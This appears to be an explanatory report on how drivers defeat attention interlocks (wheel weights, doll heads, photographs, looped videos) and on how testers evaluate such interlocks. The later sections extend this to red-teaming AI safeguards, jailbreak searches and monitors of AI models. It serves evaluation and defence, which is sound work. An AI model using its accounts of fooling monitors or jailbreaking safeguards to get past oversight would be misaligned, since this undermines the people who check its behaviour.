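Over time, drivers triggered more mild warnings but let fewer escalate. The video suggests that they had not become more attentive, although the drop in escalations alone would give that impression. Around the mildest warnings, the share of time with no hand on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, looking away from both road and screen rose by 9 points, and so did activities unrelated to driving. By the fourth week, drivers who let go of the wheel after a warning did so about a second sooner than in the first.

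Drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings in the first week and 43% in the fourth. One plausible reason for the drop is that resting a hand on the wheel did not prevent the warning.

Whether these drivers defeated the interlock is debatable. They gave it responses that Tesla had chosen to accept, and some may have thought the car required nothing more. But nudging the wheel to keep using a phone is deliberate, so it counts as defeat in the broad sense.

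The study was small and had no comparison group with different warnings, and the drivers were getting used to the car as well as to Autopilot. Still, the pattern is probably not unique to Tesla. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes a month-long study of 29 people in a Volvo, who ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than off. Some of them drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, but the researchers could not be sure the update made a difference.

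### Doll heads and photographs in 2026

In October 2025, Tesla released a software update in China that monitors drivers for distraction. By June 2026, Chinese online shops were selling miniature plastic heads, many modelled on celebrities, to put in front of the cabin camera. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) reports that sellers charge $20 to $50 and advertise the heads as travel companions or dashboard decorations. Miami Herald's *People Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Tesla's Driver Monitoring System* adds that other drivers use photographs, lenticular prints that seem to blink when the viewing angle changes, or small screens that loop a video of a moving face.

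The position of a driver-monitoring camera affects how easily it can be fooled. Most carmakers put the camera behind the steering wheel or on the pillar beside the windscreen, but Tesla's sits above the rear-view mirror, according to Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla*. A small object near the mirror can block the camera's view of the driver and appear in the driver's place.

The best-documented user is an anonymous Model 3 owner. According to NDTV's *At $10, "The Rock" Will "Assist" You Drive Tesla, Fool Safety Cameras*, he kept a doll's head in place for about 250 miles of a 400-mile trip and went up to 30 minutes without a warning, while eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other.

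Gatollari reports in *Man Turns On Full Self-Driving In His Tesla* that in July a Model Y driver posted a video showing a photograph of himself placed in front of the car's camera. The driver claimed that this let him read or use his phone while the car drove him home. Someone had posted a picture of a similar trick on Reddit in 2022.

These reports are weaker evidence than AAA's test. Most of the June articles draw on one report in Wired, and the rest are videos by people showing off a trick that had worked, so failed attempts are missing. Attack of the Fanboy's *Tesla's driver-monitoring system are treating miniature plastic doll heads as real humans* quotes a seller's advertising claim that the video screens have an error rate of zero. The owner on the 400-mile trip was using the older highway Autopilot, so his trip is weak evidence about the monitoring that Tesla updated in June, and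 nobody has reported which software the Model Y was running. The reports do establish that a static object could pass for an attentive driver in some Teslas on the road in 2026, but not how often the trick works or how many people use it.

### What each countermeasure stops

Coded actuators are the oldest defense against substitution. A simple magnetic switch on a machine guard accepts any suitable magnet, while a coded one accepts only an actuator with the right code. ISO's machinery standard calls the coding low if there are fewer than ten variants and high if there are more than a thousand. With nine variants, at least two of any ten such machines must have interchangeable actuators. High coding prevents workers from using a spare from the next machine, but they can still unscrew the guard's own actuator and leave it in the switch, or bridge the switch with a wire.

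A driver-monitoring camera can't require a code in this way, because it has to accept the face of anyone who might legitimately be driving. The nearest equivalent is an identity check. *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD* (Jadhav, 2026) reports code suggesting that Tesla may block its supervised self-driving if the person does not match an approved driver profile. Such a check should reject Cristiano Ronaldo's face but might well accept the Model Y driver's photograph, which showed the driver himself.

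Cheating is harder when sensors of different kinds must agree. In 2021, the weight that fooled torque sensors failed on touch-sensing wheels, and the printed glasses could not have fooled a wheel sensor. Electrek suggests comparing the head with the posture of the body, which would expose a head hanging near the mirror with no shoulders below it. The new sensor has to supplement the old one, because if a camera replaces the torque check, the driver still needs only one gadget, a doll instead of a weight. Requiring agreement also increases wrongful blocks. If a camera wrongly blocks 2% of attentive stretches and a touch sensor 3%, the two together block up to 5%. Hands-free systems also can't require touch.

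Liveness checks look for signs that a face belongs to a living person who is present now. Auto.cz's *Řidiči přechytračují kamery hlídající pozornost. Stačí plastová hlavička* reports that critics complain Tesla's camera lacks the check that an ordinary smartphone has. Each type of liveness check has gaps. A blink test catches a photograph or a doll, but not a looped video. A depth test catches a photograph or a video, but not a doll, because a doll has depth. A system that required both tests would force a cheater to build a three-dimensional object that moves convincingly.

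A liveness check may itself be a classifier, with a classifier's weaknesses. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on face authentication systems that use a neural network to detect spoofs. The researchers altered face images slightly, showed them on a screen and filmed the screen with a phone from several angles, and found that the systems remained vulnerable.

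Peri and Wool propose a different test for video that an attacker inserts between camera and computer. The system randomly changes the camera's settings during transmission and checks that the images change accordingly, which recorded images won't. They developed the test after finding that monitoring only the network traffic or the video catches naive attackers but not sophisticated ones. It would not detect a screen held in front of the lens, because the real camera is still filming and responds to every change. To detect the screen, the system would have to change the scene, perhaps by varying the infrared light in the cabin and looking for the effect on the driver's skin.

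Irregular prompts are supposed to prevent drivers from learning the schedule, but AAA's results are discouraging. The Tesla warned after 37 to 39 seconds every time, while the Hyundai's delay varied from under 20 seconds to about 2 minutes. The researchers still evaded warnings for more than five minutes on average in both cars. Irregular timing catches a driver who waits until the last moment, but not one who responds more often than the shortest delay or uses a weight on the wheel to simulate a constant response.

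If a product refuses to run when its sensor is blocked, covering the sensor gains the operator nothing. Teslarati reports that Tesla's manual warns that obstructing the cabin radar disengages the automation. Tesla also warned owners that driver assistance would stop if the camera was obstructed, and Attack of the Fanboy suggests that this pushed them towards doll heads. If so, the measure worked against blocking but led owners to show the camera a fake face instead. Refusing to run can also penalize honest drivers, because low sun or dark glasses can leave the camera without a usable signal.

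Locking drivers out of the automation after repeated warnings gives them a reason to stay attentive. AAA's researchers received dozens of warnings from the camera systems in ten minutes but kept the automation because they responded to each one. AAA therefore recommends disabling the automation for the rest of the drive after too many first warnings, even if the driver responds to them all. This would catch people who have learned when warnings come and respond just after each one. In the IIHS study, Tesla's lockout applied only to ignored warnings, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three of the four drivers locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within about two seconds.

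A stricter lockout also makes the sensor's errors more harmful. One torque sensor gave half its mild warnings to people who had a hand on the wheel, so AAA's rule would have locked out many drivers for holding the wheel too gently. A maker needs a sensor that is seldom wrong before it can penalize every warning. Counting warnings also doesn't stop a driver whose doll's head fools the monitoring, because no warnings are issued. According to Gatollari, Tesla can permanently disable the feature for drivers who circumvent the monitoring, but this also depends on detecting the trick.

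None of these measures stops altered software, which can bypass every sensor in the car. Electrek reports that Tesla had to act against more than 100,000 vehicles with hacked devices that enabled its self-driving software in countries that had not approved it. To prevent this, the maker has to protect and check the software itself.

### Did cameras solve the problem?

The natural remedy for wheel weights was a camera that watches the driver, which a weight cannot fool, and safety advocates had good reasons to ask for one. A Consumer Reports expert pointed out in 2021 that a hand on the wheel does not mean the driver is looking at the road. Consumer Reports noted that BMW, Ford, GM and Subaru already tracked the driver's eyes or head. In AAA's test, cameras warned an inattentive driver after about 7 seconds, compared with nearly a minute for steering-wheel sensors, and even drivers who evaded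 the cameras had to keep looking up.

A gadget removes this last advantage. AAA's researchers had to work at fooling the cameras, and AAA hoped that the effort would deter people. A doll's head, like the weight before it, costs very little, takes a moment to put up and works for as long as it stays there. The driver on the 400-mile trip went 30 minutes without a warning, 13 times the average that AAA's researchers managed against cameras without tools.

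The 2026 cases all concern one carmaker with an unusually placed camera, and doll heads would be much more awkward to use with a camera behind the steering wheel. But in 2021, printed glasses fooled an infrared camera in a Cadillac, so neither infrared light nor another carmaker's design guarantees protection.

The claim holds for inattention but not for cheating. Most drivers who glance at a phone will never buy a plastic head, and for them a warning after a few seconds is a large improvement. If one driver in ten used a plastic head, the other nine would still be better off than with a torque sensor. But those nine probably don't account for most of the danger. In the IIHS study, one of the 14 drivers caused three quarters of the lockouts, and drivers like that have the most use for a plastic head.

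## Testing whether an interlock resists manipulation

To find out whether an interlock would stop someone with a plastic head or a wheel weight, a tester has to try to cheat it. Testing organisations mostly do this with fixed protocols, which list in advance the manipulations, the equipment, the number of attempts and the response that counts as a pass. Every product gets the same tests, so buyers can compare cars, and a maker that disputes a result can repeat the test. However, the result covers only the manipulations on the list.

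### Foil, cheesecloth and an ankle weight

The test equipment in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) consists of black foil to cover the camera, a baseball cap and thin cheesecloth to hide the driver's face, a 5-pound ankle weight, and a foam block the size of a smartphone. An IIHS driver uses it on a straight road in daylight, either at the speed limit or, on a test track, at 45 mph.

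| What the driver does | Response needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Covers the camera or their own face, then tries to switch the assistance on | The assistance stays off, or a warning starts within 5 seconds |
| Covers the camera or their own face while the assistance is running | Warning within 10 seconds |
| Looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, moving only the eyes | Warning within 15 seconds |
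| Looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, moving the head as well | Warning within 15 seconds |
| Takes both hands off the wheel and holds the foam block | Warning within 15 seconds |
| Holds the foam block with the ankle weight strapped to the wheel | Warning within 15 seconds |

Of the IIHS tests, only the ankle weight feeds a sensor a false signal. The foil and the cheesecloth block the camera's view, and the other tests check for ordinary inattention. IIHS runs the weight test on any car that monitors the driver through the steering wheel. If the weight switches the assistance off, the test driver moves it or removes some of its 1-pound pieces until the assistance stays on. Somebody cheating at home would do the same, so a tester who gave up after the first position would overrate the car.

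IIHS runs each test three times and scores the worst attempt. Between attempts, the driver gets out, locks the car, unlocks it and restarts it, so that nothing the system registered carries over to the next attempt.

A system gets credit for tracking the eyes and head only if it also passes both camera-covering tests and at least one of the two face-covering tests. A gaze tracker that foil can defeat therefore gets no credit. Systems that monitor eyes, head and hands get a good rating for driver monitoring, and the rating drops one grade for each one a system doesn't monitor.

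The IIHS rating covers seven categories, including driver monitoring, warnings, emergency procedures and whether the assistance works with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off. IIHS adds up demerits across the categories, with up to 30 for poor driver monitoring and up to 50 for poor safety features. A total of 50 or more makes the overall rating poor.

### The first 14 systems

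In March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. For driver monitoring alone, it rated none good and eight poor.

The overall rating is a bad measure of how well a system resists manipulation. Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of the 14. They warned immediately when the tester covered the lens or the driver's face, and failed only to detect that the driver's hands were busy. Both still received a poor overall rating, because a poor result for safety features carries 50 demerits, which is enough on its own. General Motors' Super Cruise had poor driver monitoring but did well elsewhere, so its category ratings add up to 46 demerits and it was rated marginal, one grade above Ford. A fleet manager worried about cheating drivers should use the driver-monitoring column in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* instead of the overall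 rating.

Newer ratings are hard to find. In early 2026 that page still listed the same 14 systems, and the two Tesla entries were for 2023 software that preceded a recall that December. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the redesigned Tesla Model Y won the institute's top award in September. That award depends on crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention systems, but not on the safeguards rating, so it doesn't show whether the cabin camera would mistake a photograph for a driver.

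The protocol also leaves out drivers who have learned the timing of the warnings. To test the warnings, the IIHS driver looks down with both hands off the wheel and ignores every warning for up to 35 seconds. The system gets credit for a lockout if it refuses to restart the assistance after beginning to slow the car. A driver who responds to each warning and then looks away again, as AAA's researchers did, never triggers the slowdown or the lockout.

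### Euro NCAP's dossier and spot checks

Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker for most of its evidence. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker submits a dossier at least two months before testing, and a laboratory then checks a sample of the claims. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) has sections for the carmaker's predictions, its results, and the data behind its true and false positives.

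Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets out which people and conditions the dossier must cover. The system must work for drivers from their late teens to age 80, on all six steps of a standard skin-tone scale, with beards longer than 15 centimetres, and in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux by day. In some conditions the system may fail as long as the car informs the driver within ten seconds. These include very dark sunglasses, a hat, and a hand on top of the steering wheel that blocks the camera.

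In a spot check, the test driver watches the road for four seconds, then turns the head or eyes to a set place, such as the glovebox or a passenger's face, and looks there for up to five seconds. The maker declares in advance how long a single glance can last before the system classes it as distraction, and this time must be between 3 and 4 seconds. The warning must come within 0.2 seconds of the declared time. For repeated short glances, where the system adds up the time spent looking away, the tolerance is 2 seconds.

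Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the places the maker claims to cover for each type of movement. For every test, it also randomly selects one of four accessories for the driver to wear: a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask. The protocol lists five places for long glances in which the driver turns their head toward something unrelated to driving. With four accessories, that makes 20 combinations, of which the laboratory might try three. The maker doesn't choose which three, so it has good reason to make all 20 work, though the strength of that incentive depends on how likely a failure is to be caught.

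Euro NCAP is adding variation to its driver assistance tests from 2026. A representative quoted in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings* explains the change by saying that there is a formula for five stars and "everyone knows how to do it".

Euro NCAP also checks for false warnings, which IIHS does not score. A test driver takes the car on public roads and notes every distraction alert they get while looking at the road and every drowsiness alert they get while feeling wide awake. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. This is useful because a maker could otherwise pass the spot checks with a system so sensitive that drivers would look for a way round it.

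Neither Euro NCAP's test procedure nor its Driver Engagement protocol includes a fake driver, such as a photograph, a dummy's head, a mask or a video. The caps and sunglasses in the tests are things that honest drivers wear, and a real driver always wears them. The random draw can't add a fake driver, because Euro NCAP draws only from its own list. In the test closest to a manipulation, the driver grips the top of the steering wheel for at least ten seconds, to see whether the car reports that its camera is blocked. This test applies to cameras in the instrument cluster. Cameras near the mirror, where Tesla puts its own, are exempt unless the maker has declared that something else blinds them. These versions date from July 2026, a month after the press reported that Chinese shops were selling doll heads.

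Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately, under a scheme that deals more directly with cheating. Its *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) no longer gives any of the five points for hands-on monitoring to a car that detects hands only through steering torque, because a weight on the wheel can fool that sensor. To score for detecting distraction, a car must also end the assistance within ten seconds if something blocks the driver monitoring, and prevent it from restarting until the monitoring works again.

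The protocol offers four bonus points for locking the driver out for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within half an hour, even if the driver responded to each warning. That is close to what AAA recommended in 2022. But the score for detecting distraction is capped at 20, including the bonus, so a car that already has all 20 points earns no extra points by adding a lockout.

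These rules penalise wheel weights and covered cameras. To cheat a car that meets them, someone has to show the camera a face, which is the one manipulation Euro NCAP's driver-monitoring tests leave out.

### What the law requires on misuse and tampering

UN Regulation 171, which sets the approval rules for partial driving automation, requires the maker to take measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse and against unauthorised changes to hardware and software. That should cover doll heads, but the requirement is so general that the maker and the approval authority must decide which tricks to try, how often, and what counts as a pass.

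According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the proposed second series of amendments contains stronger monitoring of driver disengagement, validation through physical tests and monitoring of cars in service, and mandatory reporting. It would also let the systems do more, including starting manoeuvres themselves and operating for phases without asking for hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative welcomed the changes to driver monitoring but worried that the extensions bring these systems too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that looking at the road doesn't show that a driver is ready to take over.

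Hands-off driving also makes spoofing easier, because the car can no longer check for a hand on the wheel in addition to a face. A rule that allows hands-off driving therefore needs a test with fake faces more than the rule it replaces did.

The EU now requires a driver distraction warning in all new cars sold in Europe (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). Drivers can switch the warning off, so they have no reason to fool it, and the rule doesn't need spoofing tests as long as the camera only issues warnings. But a carmaker may use the same camera to decide whether the steering assistance keeps running. Approval for the warning shows that the camera notices a real person looking down, not how it responds to a photograph.

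### Breath-alcohol locks

The people who write the tests for breath-alcohol locks assume that the user wants to beat the device. NHTSA published model specifications for these locks in 1992, for US states to use in their own programmes, and revised them in 2013. The specifications include circumvention tests, in which the laboratory gives the lock alcohol-free air that doesn't come from a person, or breath filtered to remove the alcohol, and checks whether the engine will start.

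The European standard for alcohol interlocks, EN 50436, also tests for manipulation. Its first part covers interlocks for offenders, and its second covers those that firms install as a precaution, such as in buses. The standard can therefore set stricter requirements where the motive to cheat is stronger, whereas driver-monitoring tests make no such distinction.

Makers of breath-alcohol locks have responded with checks on the sample. A lock may measure the temperature and pressure of the breath, or require the user to blow in a learned pattern or to hum while blowing, which a balloon can't do. These checks don't stop a sober friend from blowing into the device, which provides a genuine sample from the wrong person. Locks therefore request further samples at irregular intervals during the trip, and some programmes require a camera that photographs whoever is blowing.

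Breath-alcohol laboratories test interlocks against the cheap tricks that users are known to try. Driver-monitoring laboratories could do the same at little cost, testing cabin cameras with a printed photograph, a lenticular print, a looped video and a doll's head. These four artefacts would leave far more untested than the equivalent list for a breath-alcohol lock, because a face classifier accepts an enormous range of images, while there are only so many ways to produce warm air without alcohol in it.

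### Counting accepted fakes

Engineers who build face and fingerprint recognition have agreed on how to report this kind of test. Their standard is ISO/IEC 30107-3, which ISO publishes jointly with the electrotechnical standards body IEC. It calls each showing of something to the sensor a presentation. A presentation may be genuine, or it may be an attack with an artefact such as a mask. The standard groups artefacts into types that share a production method, and defines two error rates:

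- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the number of attack presentations that the system takes for genuine, divided by all attack presentations with that type of artefact. Testers calculate it separately for each type.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the number of genuine presentations that the system takes for attacks, divided by all genuine presentations.

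Both error rates are needed, measured at the same threshold, because a camera that rejected every face would have an APCER of zero. For a car, the genuine presentations should come from the whole range of drivers on Euro NCAP's list.

Suppose a laboratory shows a driver-monitoring camera five types of artefact, 100 times each. The figures are invented.

| Artefact | Accepted as an attentive driver, out of 100 |
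|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 0 |
| Glasses with printed eyes | 0 |
| Lenticular print | 2 |
| Looped video on a small screen | 8 |
| Doll's head | 60 |
| Average | 14 |

An average of 14% suggests that about one attempt in seven works. But nobody picks an artefact at random. Someone who wants to cheat reads online what works and buys the doll's head, and for that person the rate is 60%. The average also depends on how many hopeless artefacts the laboratory includes. If it added five more sizes of printed photograph, all of which the camera rejected, the average would fall to 7% without any change to the camera. That is why the standard asks for a rate per type, and why the number to look at is the highest one. (The standard takes the highest among artefacts of comparable difficulty, since a silicone mask that costs thousands is a different threat from a toy.)

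A test of a car also needs to measure how long a fake works, which the standard's yes-or-no count leaves out. A phone decides once whether to unlock, but a car keeps checking, so a fake is useless if it works for five seconds but dangerous if it works for half an hour. AAA measured how long its researchers could go between warnings. A laboratory could do the same for each artefact, or set a limit in advance and count an attack as successful if the assistance ran for, say, two minutes without a warning.

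### What a run of failed attacks proves

A single success shows that a manipulation can work, but if every attempt fails, that is weaker evidence that it can't. The evidence gets stronger with more attempts.

Say the manipulation has a probability p of fooling the system on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run of failures would be a strange coincidence. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make the run less likely than 5%. The highest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, and it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

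p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attacks in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

(For larger n, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

A car passes the IIHS weight test if the trick fails three times. That result is still compatible with a trick that works on 63% of attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but three trials are too few to show it. A trick that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one test out of eight. Scoring the worst attempt helps, because the car fails if the trick works even once, but a system that misses the weight one time in ten still has a 73% chance of passing.

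The IIHS test is still useful. If the car checks for touch on the wheel and a weight can't imitate a hand, the engineer has a physical reason to expect the fourth attempt to go like the first three, and the three trials mostly confirm that the sensor works as described. The statistics matter much more for a classifier, because nobody can say why it rejected the photograph and a slightly different angle might change the result.

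An operator who keeps trying can defeat an interlock even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. At a 1% success rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A lockout after a few warnings therefore helps against deliberate gaming as well as inattention, because it limits how many attempts a driver gets on each trip.

### Why repeating a trial adds so little

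The formula assumes independent attempts, but repeated trials on one car are far from independent. The same driver straps the same weight to the same spot, in the same weather, on a car running the same software. Restarting the car, as IIHS requires, clears the system's memory but changes nothing else. If a classifier rejects a photograph at noon from 40 centimetres away, it will very probably reject it again a minute later, so the tester learns almost nothing from the second attempt.

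Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If a laboratory uses several set-ups with m attempts in each, it divides the total number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here ρ measures how alike the results within a set-up are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the first attempt decides all the others. If the laboratory shows three photographs 100 times each and ρ is 0.9, the divisor is about 90. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 59%.

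The remedy is to vary the set-up between attempts. A verifier learns much more from 59 attempts with different heads, positions, lighting and drivers, spread over several cars, than from 59 attempts with one head on one afternoon. Euro NCAP's random accessories add some of this variation, but with so few spot checks they do more to deter the maker from cheating than to measure an error rate.

Time limits how many attempts a laboratory can make. If each attempt takes five minutes, including the restart and the drive back up to speed, 59 attempts take about five hours and 299 take about 25. Testing four artefacts 59 times each would take two and a half working days per car. That is feasible for a carmaker with a few models, but less so for an organisation that rates dozens of cars a year. A sensible compromise would be to try many artefacts a few times each and save the long runs for those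 that come close to working.

### Attacks that aren't on the list

The bound applies only to the manipulation the laboratory tried. If ankle weights fail to fool the interlock 299 times, a verifier can say that they rarely work on that car, but has learned nothing about doll heads. For an untested trick, n is zero and the upper bound on its success rate is 100%.

A car that resists all eight listed attacks may not resist most others, because the eight are not a random sample of possible attacks. Test designers choose tricks that they know about and can reproduce safely, while drivers look for tricks that the maker missed. Publishing the list makes the results even less representative, because the maker can fix those eight weaknesses first. Some fixes also stop attacks outside the test. For example, replacing a torque sensor with one that detects touch defeats weights of every shape. Other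 fixes may work only on the test, as when a maker trains its classifier on pictures of drivers under grade 90 cheesecloth.

Organisations should add new tricks to their lists as drivers discover them, since a photograph and a doll's head would cost less than the foil and ankle weight already in the test kit. But a list updated this way will always lag behind what drivers are doing. IIHS wrote its protocol when wheel weights were the familiar gadget, and the first widely reported doll heads appeared two years later.

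## Adversarial testing without a fixed list of attacks

Adversarial testing, which AI companies call red teaming, can find tricks such as the doll's head before drivers do. People or programs search for any way to make the interlock permit what it should block, and use the result of each attempt to choose the next one.

Random stress testing also goes beyond a fixed list, but it doesn't use earlier results to choose the next test. A carmaker might record thousands of hours of driving with different people, glasses and weather to measure how often the camera errs by accident. Suppose one combination of object, angle and light in 100,000 passes for an attentive driver. A thousand random combinations have about a 1% chance of including one that passes. A tester who notices that the camera's attention score rises from 20 to 35 when she turns an object will keep turning it, and may find a combination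 that passes within an afternoon.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives an idea of how much expert guidance improves a search for attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques for jailbreaking chat models, or getting past their safeguards. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts, and counted those that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the guided ones met this threshold. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 random and 231 guided attacks did.

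Feedback doesn't always help attackers, though. In the tests described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), attackers who adapted a prompt over several rounds did no better than those who repeated the first round.

### Designing the search

The test design starts with the harm, which for the car is that steering assistance keeps running while nobody watches the road. If the brief said only "fool the camera", the testers would ignore hacked software that bypasses the camera.

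Next comes the attacker. An interlock that stops one kind may be useless against another:

| | Bored driver | Paid expert | Deploying company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Watch a film on the way home | Build a gadget to sell | Fewer interruptions across a fleet |
| Time | An evening | Weeks | Months, if it saves money on every vehicle |
| Access | Their own car and online videos | Several cars and a workshop | Service tools, settings and administrator accounts |

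Testers who assume that only drivers will try to cheat will never check whether a haulage firm can switch off the warnings for all its lorries from the office. The choice of attacks can also distort the results of tests of AI safeguards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a case study in November 2026 in which the choice of attack strategy undermined claims that monitors of AI models were reliable.

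Testers often get more access than an attacker would have, because this saves time. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could probe others separately. The same would be useful in a car that requires both a hand on the wheel and a face in view of the camera. With the touch sensor disabled, a tester can find weaknesses in the camera check even when the two checks together still stop the attack.

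The budget should cover people, hours, money, test units and the testers' skill. A European standard, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), defines competence levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that a laboratory can plan the time in advance. Hours are still hard to compare, partly because testers may report their own, as participants did in the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It also matters how the hours are divided, because 20 people who spend ten hours each will mostly try the same obvious ideas, while one person with 200 hours can get to the unusual ones.

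An attack should count as successful only if the harm occurred, because it can get past the check and still achieve nothing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* counts an attack only if the monitor missed it and the model's answer was judged at least as harmful as a baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* requires the answer to score at least half of what a model without safeguards scores on the same question. For the car, the two-minute limit suggested for fake faces would need a second condition, that the driver is looking away from the road.

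The stopping rule needs to be in writing before the search begins, since a maker will be tempted to stop while the results look good. Testers who stop at the first success learn how long it took to get past the interlock once, but not whether 20 other attacks would also work. If they use the whole budget, they learn roughly how many attacks work.

Repairing a product during testing leaves less time to test the repaired version. If testers have 40 hours, get past the interlock after six, and find nothing in the remaining 34 once the maker has repaired the weakness, the repaired product has survived only 34 hours of searching. A strict rule would require a full 40-hour search after every fix.

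Retesting only the attack that worked gives little evidence about other attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak that solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks during internal testing and none after OpenAI added safeguards, but that result covers only one attack. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more thorough retest, in which OpenAI reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new ones. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on its benchmark, so stopping there would have suggested that nothing was wrong. The new searches found further jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated.

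### How security engineers score an attack

After a search finds several attacks, the maker has to decide which to fix first. Security engineers rank them by attack potential, a score for the effort an attack takes. The method comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. As Ruiz Gualda (2009) explains in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, the developer states the attack potential of the assumed attackers, and evaluators test whether the product resists attackers of that strength.

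ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes the same approach. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how analysts use it to rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. They give points for five factors and add them up:

| Factor | Points in ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
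| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

The Common Criteria method uses the same points, with more steps for time. The two standards name the totals differently:

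| Total | Attack potential required (Common Criteria) | Feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

A low total therefore means that an attack takes little effort, which is bad for the maker. The score measures effort, not probability. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from itemis, which makes security analysis software, explains that it does so because attackers choose the easiest path. A product's resistance therefore depends on its lowest-scoring attack.

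### A doll's head and a data line

In one hypothetical attack on a driver-monitoring camera, the driver hangs a doll's head in front of the lens. In a second hypothetical attack, a specialist feeds false images into the data line between the camera and the car's computer. The specialist needs up to a month, some restricted technical documents, specialised equipment and a car to take apart.

| Factor | Doll's head | Data line, the specialist | Data line, a buyer of the finished adapter |
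|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | High |

The doll's head can do far more damage than false images sent over the data line, even though those images could be perfect and no liveness check at the lens would notice them. Suppose a carmaker has 500,000 cars on the road, 1% of drivers buy a head, and it works in 60% of their cars. That leaves 3,000 cars with nobody supervising them, compared with perhaps ten whose owners have the specialist skills to attack the data line. Making the data line harder to attack, so that it scores 25 instead of 18, would do nothing about those 3,000.

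The last column is the exception. If the specialist turns the attack into an adapter and sells it, the buyers need no skill and hardly any time. Sellers of Tesla dongles already run this kind of business. Smartcard evaluators face the same problem. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, since repeating it may be trivial once somebody publishes a script. It then adds the two scores, because a complete attack includes both phases.

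For an interlock in a mass-market product, adding the two scores hides the fact that the specialist does the 18 points of work only once, while each buyer needs just one point of effort. A verifier should report the scores side by side and ask how easily someone could package the attack. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and treats remote attacks as much more interesting than physical ones when devices are connected.

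The scale also has no row for motive, and its totals depend heavily on guesses about time. If the data-line attack took five months instead of one, its total would jump from 18 to 31, from medium feasibility to very low. The scale is also too coarse at the low end, where a wheel weight, a doll's head and a taped guard switch all score about zero. Measuring these attacks in minutes and dollars would distinguish them better.

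### Software interlocks in AI services

Attack potential is an even coarser measure for an AI service. Anyone with an account can attack at any hour from an ordinary laptop, so window of opportunity and equipment usually score zero, leaving only time, expertise and knowledge. An expert with no inside information scores 6 in total whether the attack takes ten minutes or seven hours.

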